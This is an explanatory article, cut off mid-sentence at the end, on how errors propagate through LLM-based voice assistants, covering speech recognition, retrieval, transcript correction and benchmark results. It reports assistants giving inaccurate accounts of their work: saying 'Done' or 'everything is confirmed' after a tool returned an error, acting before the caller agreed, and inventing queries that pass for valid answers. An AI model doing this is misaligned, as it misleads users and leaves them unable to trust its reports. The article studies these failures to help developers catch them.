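# Error propagation in LLM-based voice assistants: failures in retrieval and task execution

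## How a spoken request becomes an answer or an action

A voice assistant is a program that takes a spoken request and either answers it or carries out a task, such as changing a booking or sending a message. Speech recognition first turns the request into text. In current assistants, a large language model (LLM), a model that predicts text, then interprets the request, chooses an action and writes the reply, with access to search and outside software. Speech synthesis turns the reply into speech. Each component works on the previous one's output, so a mistake at one stage enters the input of every later stage and can affect its results. Engineers call this error propagation. It can end in a silent failure, which is a wrong answer or action that comes with no error message, question or other sign that something went wrong.

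Some researchers trace these failures to misrecognized speech, others to the LLM's decisions, and others to later stages, especially search, that make small errors larger. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what each stage receives and passes on.

### The stages in order

Take the request "Move my Thursday appointment with Dr Patel to three thirty".

A detector first judges when the user has stopped talking. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *MTVA-Bench*, a test of the LLMs inside telephone agents, that such detectors sometimes split one sentence into two or three messages. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the sound into a text transcript. Only the words are passed on, so the user's tone is lost, as is the recogniser's estimate of its own confidence unless a developer passes it along separately.

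The LLM interprets the request. It receives the transcript, the conversation so far, a set of standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The instructions can be long. Across the 49 agents in the test by Mishra and colleagues, the median set was 30,834 characters long, and some agents had as many as 18 tools. From this input, the LLM has to work out that "three thirty" is the new time and not the old one, that it means the afternoon, and that it must find the appointment before moving it.

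The transcript does not contain the appointment itself, so the LLM has to retrieve it. It sends a query (Patel, Thursday) and gets back records, ideally a single calendar entry with its identifier. For a question, the search might instead run over documents or the web and return passages for the LLM to answer from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The rebuilt Siri that Apple (2026) announced in June combines retrieval and action through an orchestrator that uses the device's search index and a toolbox of actions inside apps.

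Once the entry is found, the LLM writes a tool call, which is a structured instruction to other software. The call contains the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs. Here, the name might be `move_appointment`, and the arguments might be the entry's identifier and 15:30. The calendar software runs the instruction and returns a confirmation or an error.

Finally, the LLM uses the returned result to write a sentence reporting the outcome, and speech synthesis reads it aloud unchanged. The user never sees what the calendar returned, so that sentence is all they know about it.

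The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several of these steps, which are easy to confuse. An assistant may choose a tool without running it, run it without changing the calendar, or change the calendar in a way the user did not want. The survey also describes a "commitment boundary", where a provisional interpretation becomes stored data, a plan or an executable request. Before that point, correcting a wrong guess about the day takes at most a question to the user, but afterwards someone may have to undo what the assistant did.

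### Cascades and speech-to-speech models

In a cascaded assistant, speech recognition and the LLM are separate stages, and the first passes text to the second. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, calls this a chained pipeline and recommends it when each stage needs to be visible or replaceable. A developer can store the transcript, check it before the LLM responds, and hold back the speech until the system has an approved answer.

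A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces speech without a separate transcription stage. OpenAI offers this too, as a session in which one model interprets the audio, uses tools and replies aloud. In the company's GPT-Live, which falls between the two designs, a live model listens and speaks at the same time and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

The choice between a cascade and a single model affects how easily errors can be traced. Xu and colleagues observe that a cascade's intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate, but that the design adds delay, lets errors propagate and loses whatever the text leaves out. A single model can keep the acoustic cues, but its internal decisions are harder to see. If it moves the wrong appointment, there may be no transcript to show whether it misrecognized "Thursday".

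Cascades are still the usual choice for assistants that carry out tasks, as Mishra and colleagues say. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, attributes this partly to the late arrival of tool calling in speech-to-speech models. It overstates the case by describing the cascade as the architecture of all production voice agents, since OpenAI sells a speech-to-speech model. A single model can also work much like a cascade internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with matched cascades and found that Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently.

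### The older design: intents and slots

Before LLMs, most assistants used a much more limited design to get from transcript to reply. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), traces this design to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. It was the dominant industrial approach for over thirty years and reached phones around 2010 in products such as the original Siri. The software matched the transcript to one of a fixed set of intents, the tasks it could perform, and then filled that intent's slots. For the Dr Patel request, the intent might be "reschedule appointment", with slots for the person, the day and the new time. The simplest systems asked questions until every slot had a value, queried the database, and reported back in a sentence from a hand-written template.

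The design of intents and slots is still in use. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, documentation for developers of Alexa add-ons, gives the example of a trip-planning intent with slots for the departure city, destination and date. The developer can mark a slot as required, set validation rules for its value, and write the question Alexa asks when a value breaks those rules or needs the user's confirmation.

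Older systems could also act on the recogniser's confidence. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds. Below the lowest, the system rejects the utterance ("I'm sorry, I didn't understand that"). Between the lowest and the middle threshold, it asks the user whether it has understood correctly. Between the middle and the highest, it repeats the value in its next question, and above the highest it goes ahead without confirming. The scheme doesn't catch a mistake made with high confidence, since a misheard "Tuesday" is still a valid day, but it did let the system check some uncertain values with the user.

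### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines the transcript up with a reference transcript, a verified record of what the user said, and counts the differences:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference, a correct transcript of what the user said. "Move my Thursday appointment with Dr Patel to three thirty" has ten words. If the system's transcript has "Tuesday" for "Thursday" and no other errors, then S is 1, D and I are 0, and the WER is 1/10, or 10%.

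The word error rate is also 10% if the transcript has "the" instead of "my", which would probably change nothing. The formula weights every word equally, but a wrong name, number or date can change the whole operation. Evaluators of older systems used the slot error rate, which is closer to the task. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra slots divided by the number of slots in the reference. The "Tuesday" error affects one slot out of three, so the slot error rate is 33%, while the error in "my" leaves it at 0%.

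Even a low WER can also leave many requests with errors. In *Yelling at Your TV*, a study of voice queries to Comcast's television system, Tang, Ture and Lin (2019) cite 5.6% as the best rate then reported for Google voice search and note that such rates compound over the words of a query. If each word had an independent 5.6% chance of error, a ten-word request would have a 0.944^10, or about 56%, chance of being transcribed correctly. Real errors are more clustered. In the Comcast recordings, the WER was 1% in sessions where the viewer needed only one query and 22% in sessions that took two.

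### Three failures that end in "Done"

Suppose the user has been talking to the assistant about her dentist, Dr Patel, whom she is seeing on Tuesday and Thursday. She also has a Thursday appointment with her cardiologist, a different Dr Patel. She asks the assistant to move the Thursday appointment to three thirty, meaning the one with the dentist.

In one scenario, the recogniser outputs "Tuesday" by mistake, and every later stage correctly processes the wrong word. The search finds the dentist's Tuesday entry, the calendar accepts the new time, and the assistant says "Done".

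In another case, the transcript has a WER of zero, but the search ranks the cardiologist's entry first and the LLM uses it without asking which doctor the user means. The assistant moves the cardiology appointment to three thirty and tells the user that the task is done.

The assistant can also fail only at the last step. The transcript, the entry and the arguments are all correct, but the dentist has no opening at three thirty and the calendar returns an error. The LLM writes "Done" anyway. This is a false report of completion, in which the assistant says it has done something it has not done.

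For each error, the table lists separately where it starts, where it does harm and where someone could notice it. The trace is the record of every message, search, tool call and returned result in a run.

| Failure | Where the error starts | Where it does harm | Where someone could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday for Thursday | Speech recognition | The tool call, which moves the wrong day's appointment | A transcript on a screen, or a reply that names the day |
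| The wrong Dr Patel | Retrieval, and the LLM's use of the top result | The tool call, which moves the cardiologist's appointment | The search results in the trace, or a reply that names the clinic |
| The rejected change | The spoken report | Outside the assistant, when the user turns up at three thirty | The error message in the trace, or the calendar itself |

In the top two rows, a valid tool call changes the wrong appointment. A developer who looked only at where the harm occurred might try to fix the tool call, which would help with neither failure. A fuller reply would help only partly. "I've moved Tuesday's appointment with Dr Patel to three thirty" would alert an attentive user to the mishearing. The equivalent sentence about Thursday would not reveal the wrong doctor, because both doctors have the same name, and in the case of the false report, the added detail would make it more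 convincing. OpenAI advises developers of a booking assistant to listen to the confirmation and also to check that the correct appointment was saved. Checking the saved appointment catches all three failures, though on its own it does not identify the stage at fault.

Several of these errors can occur in a single call. Mishra and colleagues open with the example of a caller who wants to change a delivery date, where the recogniser garbles one digit of the tracking number. The LLM picks the right tool but passes on the garbled number and acts before the caller has agreed to the new date. The tool returns an error, and the LLM tells the caller that everything is confirmed. A test that checked only the tool's name would score the call as a success.

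### Why multiplying the stages misleads

Multiplying the success rates of the stages in a chain gives a quick estimate of its overall reliability. If four stages each handle 95% of requests correctly, the whole chain succeeds on 0.95^4 of them, or about 81%. Nearly one request in five fails, although every stage looks good on its own. This is a fair warning against judging an assistant by its parts, but the estimate depends on assumptions that often don't hold for voice assistants.

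Multiplying the success rates assumes that the stages fail independently, but the same request may cause two stages to fail. An unusual surname, for example, is hard to transcribe and can also be hard to look up. The chain would succeed 95% of the time if all the failures fell on the same requests, and 80% of the time if no two coincided. The product is close to the bottom of that range. The percentages may also measure different things, since a figure for recognition usually refers to words and one for tool calls refers to calls.

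The larger problem is that multiplication assumes no error is ever corrected. If the user in the example had only one appointment with any Dr Patel, on Thursday, a search for Tuesday would find nothing, and the LLM could infer what she probably said or ask her. If it corrected half of all mishearings this way, the 81% would rise to about 84%. Mishra and colleagues treat such repair as part of the LLM's job and score it. However, only 32 to 40 of the scored calls per model involved any damage to the caller's words, which they consider too few for general conclusions.

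If the LLM responds to the same empty search by accepting the nearest match, such as another Tuesday appointment, it hides the mishearing and adds a wrong action to it. A later stage can also make a small error much more serious. A tracking number with one wrong digit usually does not exist, so the courier's system rejects it. But if the number belongs to another customer, the assistant reschedules that customer's parcel, and every record after the transcript looks normal.

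A success rate also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Two assistants could each fail on 19% of requests, one by asking the user to repeat the day and the other by moving the wrong appointment and saying "Done".

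## Why errors are harder to notice when a language model answers

When a voice assistant asks users to repeat part of a request, such as the day, they know it has not understood them and can try again. Assistants built before LLMs often failed in this way, partly because they could do little with requests that didn't fit their design. An LLM can respond to almost any text, so it is better at working out what users meant from a bad transcript, but it also removes several of the signs that used to show them the transcript was bad.

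### The signs that older assistants gave

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, counted the errors an older assistant, Alexa, made in daily use. They put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks and recorded the exchanges. About one exchange in four went wrong (632 of 2,552). In 145 of these, Alexa gave a stock reply such as "Sorry, I don't know about that", and in another 126 it missed the request or stayed silent. So in more than two-fifths of the errors, users could tell from a stock reply or silence that the request had failed.

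The largest group, 204 errors, had no such sign. Alexa transcribed the words correctly but gave a response the user had not asked for. Wrong answers could still be easy to spot. When one man asked about Joe Biden's family, the recogniser transcribed this as "virus family" and Alexa recited a passage about the Mayaro virus. The man noticed the error and congratulated Alexa on answering a question he hadn't asked.

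*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio et al., 2023) sorts 199 failures collected from 107 regular users into 12 categories, largely by what the user could see or hear. A light that stayed on too long or a visibly misheard word suggested a problem capturing speech, while a refusal to run a command that had worked before suggested a problem understanding it. Sometimes the answer revealed the mistake. One user asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and was given the one for Marietta, Georgia. Another asked for the product of four numbers, and the assistant read back only three of them with its result.

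Older assistants could also make errors that were hard to notice. One person asked when a local Taco Bell closed, was told "1am", and drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30pm. The assistant had apparently understood the question, and nothing in its answer suggested a problem.

### How the signs disappear

Suppose the recogniser mishears "Thursday" and produces "Move my thirty appointment with Dr Patel to three thirty".

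On a phone, the user might see this odd sentence in time to cancel the request, but on a speaker without a screen she has nothing to read. Even when there is a screen, the developer may have an LLM tidy the transcript before it is displayed, so the user sees a clean sentence that contains the LLM's guess at what she said.

If the recogniser gave "thirty" a low confidence score, an older system could say "I didn't catch that" or ask the user to confirm the day. An LLM that receives only the words cannot tell whether "thirty" scored far above "Thursday" or barely above it.

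An intent-and-slot system would reject "thirty" as a day and ask "Which day?" It would also reject a command that matched none of its intents. An LLM can interpret "my thirty appointment" as the appointment on the 30th. If the calendar has an appointment with a Dr Patel on that date, the search succeeds and the tool accepts the arguments. The calendar software checks whether the 30th is a real date, but it cannot check whether the user said it.

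The wording of the reply can also hide the mistake. An older assistant that matched the wrong keyword might read out an unrelated passage about viruses, which the user would probably notice. An LLM writes a reply that fits its interpretation of the request and the conversation so far, so the reply can sound sensible even when the interpretation is wrong.

Developers can restore some of these signs with extra work. They can pass on confidence scores, display the original transcript, require confirmation before a change, or warn the LLM that the transcript may contain errors.

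### How often the model repairs the request

The LLM's tolerance can also help the user, because the model may work out what she said and save her from repeating it.

Mahmood, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants*, found that ChatGPT could usually identify what people wanted despite Alexa's errors in capturing their speech. They connected ChatGPT to Alexa through an add-on called a skill and asked 20 people to use it to get advice about an imagined illness, plan a day in Edinburgh, and debate whether universities should have their own police. Over 969 exchanges, Alexa cut a request short, interrupted the speaker or transcribed the words wrongly 307 times. Only 58 of these errors (19%) left ChatGPT unable to identify what the person wanted.

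ChatGPT's failure rate varied with the kind of error. It failed on 6 of 70 partly captured requests, 28 of 153 transcription errors and 24 of 84 interruptions. When one participant asked about the Makars Mash Bar and what it served, Alexa transcribed the question as "Can you tell me more about the makers Nascar what they deserve?", but ChatGPT still described the right bar.

Errors in the older software around ChatGPT were much more visible because they interrupted the conversation. In 31 cases, Alexa did not recognise that it should pass a statement to the skill, and the user got no response. In 21 others, the skill crashed.

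This is good evidence that an LLM can spare users a lot of repetition, but it does not show that the answers were right. Mahmood and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT had identified the participant's intent, not whether its answers were accurate. The researchers found the transcript of the bar question in Alexa's usage log, but the person who asked it had no way of knowing how badly Alexa had garbled it. If ChatGPT had chosen a different Edinburgh bar with a similar name, the reply might have sounded just as natural.

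Some failures were still visible. When a participant asked how long it took to reach a café "by feet", ChatGPT apologised for not knowing the location of the café "near Fitz", and the strange name was a clue to what had gone wrong. But ChatGPT apologised and asked for clarification in only 12 of the 58 failures. In the other 46, participants repeated the question 40 times and moved on 6 times.

### When the model substitutes another request

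An LLM repairs a transcript by looking for a likely request that resembles the words it received. This works well when only one request fits the conversation well. If the user could mean either of two Dr Patels or two appointments, the most likely request may not be the one the user made.

*A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) examines how an LLM handles requests that its software cannot carry out. In the study's virtual-reality system, a user explores a network of school friendships and bullying with commands such as "Color nodes by gender". While correcting likely transcription mistakes, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini also checks whether the command names a concrete action and a target. If the command is unclear, the system asks a short question. Otherwise, the model chooses from 15 actions and writes the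 database queries to carry them out.

In tests on text, without speech recognition, this part of the system passed all 120 tests of ordinary commands and about 90% of 49 harder ones. In some failures, the model forced a vague or unusually worded command into the nearest available action. It also asked for clarification when the request was clear, as with "which student has the most friends".

Six other requests called for operations that none of the 15 actions could express, such as detecting cycles in the network. The system should have asked the user what she wanted, and it did so for three of them. For the other three, it invented valid queries that ran without error, so the user could have mistaken the results for answers to her questions. The invented queries also changed between repeated runs of the same request.

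Six requests are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. But the test does show how an LLM-based assistant can lose the refusal that an intent-based system gives when it finds no match for a command. The LLM wrote a match, and the database accepted the query because it was in the correct form.

The order of the steps can also hide errors. The check for unclear commands runs on the original transcript while the correction is still under way. If the correction replaces an unfamiliar word with the wrong familiar one, the check does not cover the changed transcript.

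Asking more questions would catch some of these substitutions, but users dislike unnecessary questions. Baughan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated an assistant higher when it corrected its own mistakes and lower when it tried to correct something that was already right. In the homes of the older adults, Alexa started a repair after only 29 of the 632 errors, although these attempts succeeded more often than the users' own.

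### LLM correction of transcripts

When an LLM corrects a transcript, researchers can count both its repairs and its new errors by comparing its version with a reference transcript. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* with AISHELL-1, a collection of recorded Mandarin speech. They used the character error rate, which is calculated like WER but with characters instead of words.

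The speech recogniser started with a character error rate of 5.06%. The researchers then asked DeepSeek-V2, an LLM from 2024, to correct the text and return only the corrected version. The error rate rose to 53.10%. They brought it down by adding four steps, one at a time:

| Correction method | Inserted characters | Character error rate | Noun recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12% | 5.06% | 79.3% |
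| Plain request to correct the text | 38.76% | 53.10% | 55.1% |
| First ask whether the sentence has an error | 2.10% | 8.19% | 81.7% |
| Also divide the correction into smaller steps | 0.68% | 7.05% | 72.3% |
| Also repeat until the model is confident | 0.27% | 4.89% | 77.7% |
| Also check the answer and reasoning | 0.20% | 4.69% | 81.1% |

Text that the LLM added caused most of the initial damage. In English examples of such failures, a model continued a sentence with an invented quotation, repeated the word "two" over and over, and answered a question about a hotel instead of correcting it. A simple check on length or format could catch many outputs like these, so the figure of 53.10% reflects careless use of an LLM more than errors that users would miss.

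Even a small change by the LLM can make a transcription error harder to notice. In one transcript, the LLM changed "to their hask capacity" to "to their task capacity", which was still wrong. The number of word errors stayed the same, but "hask" is not an English word and might have prompted a question, while "task" looks normal. In another example, the LLM rewrote "it must remember be one or the other" as a grammatical sentence. An error rate can show that such a correction is wrong, but it doesn't measure whether the error has become more convincing.

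The largest improvement came from first asking the LLM whether a sentence contained an error, so that it could leave correct sentences unchanged. This cut the error rate from 53.10% to 8.19%, which was still worse than the 5.06% without any correction. The rate fell below 5.06% only after the model repeated its attempts and rejected those in which it lacked confidence. Finally, the system checked that the answer had the right format and that the model had completed every reasoning step. If either check failed, it kept the original transcript.

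Even the full method introduced errors into 98 sentences that had been correct, about one for every four that it fixed. It changed 1,568 sentences in all and fully corrected 383. Most of the others contained errors both before and after the change, although Fang and colleagues report that the total number of errors fell in sentences with several mistakes. The model worked out how words should sound from the text, without using the recording, so this method may not reveal which word the speaker used when two similar-sounding words both fit the sentence.

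A stronger model, GPT-4o, did better with the same recogniser settings and the full method, reducing the character error rate from 5.06% to 4.32%. Staged correction is therefore useful, but for DeepSeek-V2 the full method used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes) as the plain request. This extra processing can add delay, which matters more in a spoken conversation than in a document that someone corrects later.

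### How often current models guess

An LLM that receives a doubtful request can act on its best guess or admit that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures a similar choice by allowing models to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 100% gives a wrong answer every time it does not give a correct one.

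The rate varies widely among current models. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall in September from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the OpenAI figures are not strictly comparable with the Gemini ones.

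A more accurate model can also give more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy in the October results, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 22 in every 100 questions wrongly. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59 correctly and 5 wrongly. Fable 5.1 would give a user more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

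Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed guessing partly on how developers measure progress. If a test rewards right answers but doesn't penalize wrong ones, a model gains by attempting every question. When the company launched its own test, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question.

In this test, some leading models often answer when they should decline, while others do so much less. A developer who relies on the LLM to say when it is unsure should test the particular model. The test does not measure how often a voice assistant would act on a garbled request, because its questions are clear and the difficulty is in recalling a fact. An assistant can also search for information or ask the user, which may reduce guessing.

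### What users notice and what they do next

If the assistant gives no warning, the user has to notice the error herself. In the home study, participants noticed about 80% of the failures that disrupted a conversation. Mahmood and colleagues counted a failure as noticed when the person reacted aloud or tried to correct it. People reacted aloud much less often, to 20% of transcription errors and 18% of responses that missed their intent. They did so for only 4% of requests that Alexa had not heard, and many simply tried again.

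The 80% figure may be too high for an assistant built on an LLM, because it comes from a version of Alexa that often refused, stayed silent or answered a clearly different question. Participants also had a ChatGPT skill for the last two weeks of the study, but people in only four of the homes tried it, mostly around the day it arrived. Their 64 exchanges are too few to show whether they would have noticed mistakes in more fluent answers.

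Noticing an error did not always lead to a solution. Participants most often repeated their request (373 times). The researchers grouped repeated attempts at the same request and counted 346 separate problems. Participants resolved 160 of these (46%) and did not try again in 108 cases. Practice did not help much either, as the error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in each of the four weeks.

Users' trust depended on the kind of failure. Baughan and colleagues showed 268 people 12 examples of failures, one from each of their categories, and asked them to rate the assistant from 0 to 100. Confidence that it would not cause harm was lowest after it had given incorrect information, at 53.6. Confidence in its ability was highest, at 62.6, after it had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request, a failure for which people tended to blame themselves. When an LLM gives a plausible answer to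 a slightly different question, the user may think she worded it badly, which could make the error harder to discover.

People who knew about a failure often became more careful for a while. One interviewee, whose assistant sometimes brought up the wrong name, went back to choosing contacts by hand for the next few calls, then tried the assistant again. Others kept using their assistants for music or simple searches but avoided the task that had gone wrong. Users who don't notice a failure have no reason to take such precautions. Unnoticed failures are also likely to be missing from the collection of 199 failures, because contributors could report only mistakes they had eventually discovered and still remembered.

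In the more recent study by Lee and colleagues, ten students explored the friendship network by voice. All of them found the commands easy to use, and one noticed that the system sometimes misread a less explicit request. The researchers did not measure how accurately the students completed the tasks, so the students' positive ratings do not indicate how many wrong results they accepted. A panel displayed the transcript and the status of each command, which could help a user spot a misheard word. But when the LLM invents a query for an unsupported request, the panel can still show a correct transcript and a command that ran successfully.

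## The case that mishearing is still the main cause

The case for blaming mishearing rests on failures like the Dr Patel example, in which the recogniser wrote "Tuesday" for "Thursday" and the assistant moved the wrong appointment even though every later stage worked correctly. Only the audio holds direct evidence of what the user said, and in a cascade the later stages never receive it. On this view, many of the failures that developers find in a search or a tool call began in the transcript, and a better LLM would still act on the wrong words.

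### What a transcript loses

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* gives this loss a definition. Let A be the sound, T the transcript and Y the thing the assistant has to get right, such as the day. I(A; Y) is the mutual information between the sound and the day, or how much the sound reduces uncertainty about the day. The "acoustic surplus" is the part of this information that the transcript drops:

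acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Suppose a user is equally likely to say Tuesday or Thursday, and a faulty recogniser writes "Tuesday" either way. The transcript then loses the one bit of information about the day that the sound carried. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that even the largest LLM cannot recover that bit from the transcript alone.

An LLM usually has more than the transcript to work with, and the calendar or the user can sometimes supply the missing information. The case for mishearing as the main cause is therefore strongest for values that the rest of the system can't predict, such as an order number or a stranger's surname.

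In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own draft transcripts with and without the recording. The model introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the correct drafts without the recording, depending on the speech dataset, and 1% to 3% with it. The instructions also differed, but the text-only ones were stricter about leaving doubtful words alone. In another test, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol". Working from the text alone, Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid. With the recording, it wrote the correct name.

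A language model can sometimes correct a recognition error from the text alone. Gemini corrected "forxa" to Forxiga, a diabetes drug, without the recording, but left the error in place when it had the recording. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 improved 35% of the sentences in one collection of West Frisian speech. In another, it improved 55% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse. It worked from the recogniser's five best guesses, which keep some of the uncertainty that a single transcript leaves out.

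### Korean questions in noise

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) measured the effect of a bad transcript when every later step stays the same. They took 1,500 questions from KorQuAD, a Korean reading test in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. Google's speech software read the questions aloud in a single voice. They then added noise at seven levels, from +20 dB, where the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, to −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

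Whisper large-v3 transcribed each recording, and four LLMs answered the transcribed question using the correct text of the passage. Each LLM also answered the original written question, which shows how well it would do with a perfect transcript. The scores below are exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

| | Written question | Clean speech | +5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
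| Character error rate | none | 3.2% | 6.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 45.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 56.9% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.0% | 50.5% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 78.2% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 51.5% |

On written questions, the best LLM scored 21 points more than the worst. In the heaviest noise, each of the four LLMs kept between 63% and 69% of its score on written questions. More capable LLMs gave more right answers at every noise level, but they were no better at making up for what the recogniser had lost. Jung and Choi conclude that information lost in recognition is the main bottleneck.

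In the same results, however, clean speech lowered the LLMs' scores by only 1% to 2%, so mishearing mattered much only when the noise was severe. Even with about half the characters wrong, the LLMs kept around two-thirds of their performance, probably because the passage narrowed down what the question could be. When a caller gives an account number, the LLM has no such passage to help it correct a misheard digit.

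Small errors could still change a question completely. Many Korean words of Chinese origin are built from one-syllable units, and Korean writes each syllable as a single character, so one wrong character can produce a different word. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the calendar of "the first dynasty".

Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts that differed from the original by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B answered 53.4% of these correctly, compared with 72.9% of the full set of written questions, although the one-character cases may also have been harder questions to begin with. The error was in a content word in 88% of these transcripts. In the rest, it was in a particle, a short ending that marks a word's grammatical role. The model did slightly better with particle errors (55.3%) than with content-word errors (53.2%).

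Warning the LLM about transcription errors did little to improve its answers. The researchers added a note to the prompt saying that the question came from speech recognition, might contain errors, and should be read for its original intent. On a scale from 0 to 1, average exact match over the noisy recordings changed by −0.007 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.035 for SOLAR, +0.006 for Qwen2.5-32B and −0.003 for EXAONE. This fits the view that the transcripts had lost the information needed to answer, since a warning might have helped if the models were just trusting the transcripts too much. It could also mean that these models are poor at using such a hint. All four date from 2024 or earlier and have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far from the strongest LLMs of late 2026.

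### The same tasks by text and by speech

The Korean test involved no tools, so it cannot show how a misheard word becomes a failed action. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies, taken from an existing text benchmark, and with banking tasks that involve long numbers. One copy of Qwen3-Omni, an open model with 30 billion parameters, played the assistant, and another played the caller. They either wrote or spoke to each other. The tasks, tools, databases and scoring were the same in both versions, and the tool calls were always text.

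| Share of runs with | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| A misheard value | 2% | 32% |
| A tool error | 26% | 42% |
| A dead loop (repeating a call that has already failed) | 18% | 29% |

A text run has no audio, so the 2% must be values the model got wrong for some reason other than mishearing. The rise to 32% with audio is the best evidence that mishearing is the main cause, because the same model almost never got these values wrong when it could read them.

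Fan and colleagues connect the three rows. A caller gives an order number, and the assistant chooses the right tool and the right argument but gets one character wrong. The database has no such order and returns an error. The assistant repeats the identical call, with the same result, until it has used up its 50 steps, and the run scores zero. A developer who looked only at the outcome or the last tool call would see that the assistant ran out of steps or that a lookup failed, and would miss the wrong character that caused both many steps earlier.

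The chain is plausible, but the rates are totals for each failure and don't show how many runs included every step. If speech added its errors on top of the ones that occur in text, about 62% of both the tool-error rate (26 of the 42 points) and the dead loops would remain even with perfect hearing. Mishearing also doesn't force an assistant to repeat a failed call. The database's error was a warning, and the assistant could have asked the caller to spell the number.

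Qwen3-Omni processes audio without transcribing it first, so there is no transcript to check for mishearings. When a tool call contains a wrong value, the trace doesn't show whether the model misheard the value or made a mistake while reasoning. The text runs suggest that reasoning alone rarely produces a wrong value. However, the trace would look the same if the model playing the caller had mispronounced a digit.

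A spoken confirmation would not reliably show whether the model had misheard. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* (Brückner, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 by Parloa, a company that sells AI phone agents. When the model repeated codes aloud, it made clearly more mistakes than its transcript did, while the value it passed to other software matched the transcript. A tester who judged only by the spoken reply would have mistaken these speaking errors for mishearing.

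### What training changed

Fan and colleagues then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task several times and learns from the attempts that score best. The assistant made four attempts at each task but learned very little at first, because in 84% of these groups of four, every attempt got the same score, nearly always zero. The researchers therefore added 0.1 points for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one. An attempt that looked up the customer correctly but failed later now scored higher than one that never found the customer, and 99.6% of the groups contained score differences the assistant could learn from.

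Training raised the model's success rate from 24% to 53% on *τ-Voice* (2026), an outside benchmark of simulated customer-service calls with different voices, telephone-quality sound and a different program playing the caller. The rate rose from 24% to 62% on airline tasks, from 45% to 73% on retail, and from 4% to 24% on telecoms. The benchmark draws on the same set of tasks as SpeechGym, so the result shows that the skill carries over to new voices and callers but gives little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

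The gain could come from better hearing or better choices of action, because the training changed the part of the model that handles both, and the scores don't separate them. The clearest change was in what the assistant did after a mishearing. It recovered in 62% of such cases, up from 42%, and the share of tasks with dead loops fell from 14% to 5%. It asked callers to spell their names, retried a search with the corrected spelling, or looked the customer up by a different detail. The reward had no term for spelling, but these habits led to more successful calls.

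So the lost information was often recoverable, because the caller still had it. This weakens the claim that a mishearing determines the outcome, though many failures still start with one. It also makes the assistant's decision whether to ask the caller part of the cause.

### Stronger models and exact values

SpeechGym's model is about the same size as the two largest in the Korean test, and before training it scored below the commercial systems on *τ-Voice*. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested three commercial speech-to-speech models: OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and xAI's Grok Voice. In each of 200 short calls, the assistant had to fill in missing values in a customer record, usually just one, such as a name, an address or a date. The simulated caller was very cooperative and would spell a value accurately or correct a mistake if the assistant gave it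 the chance.

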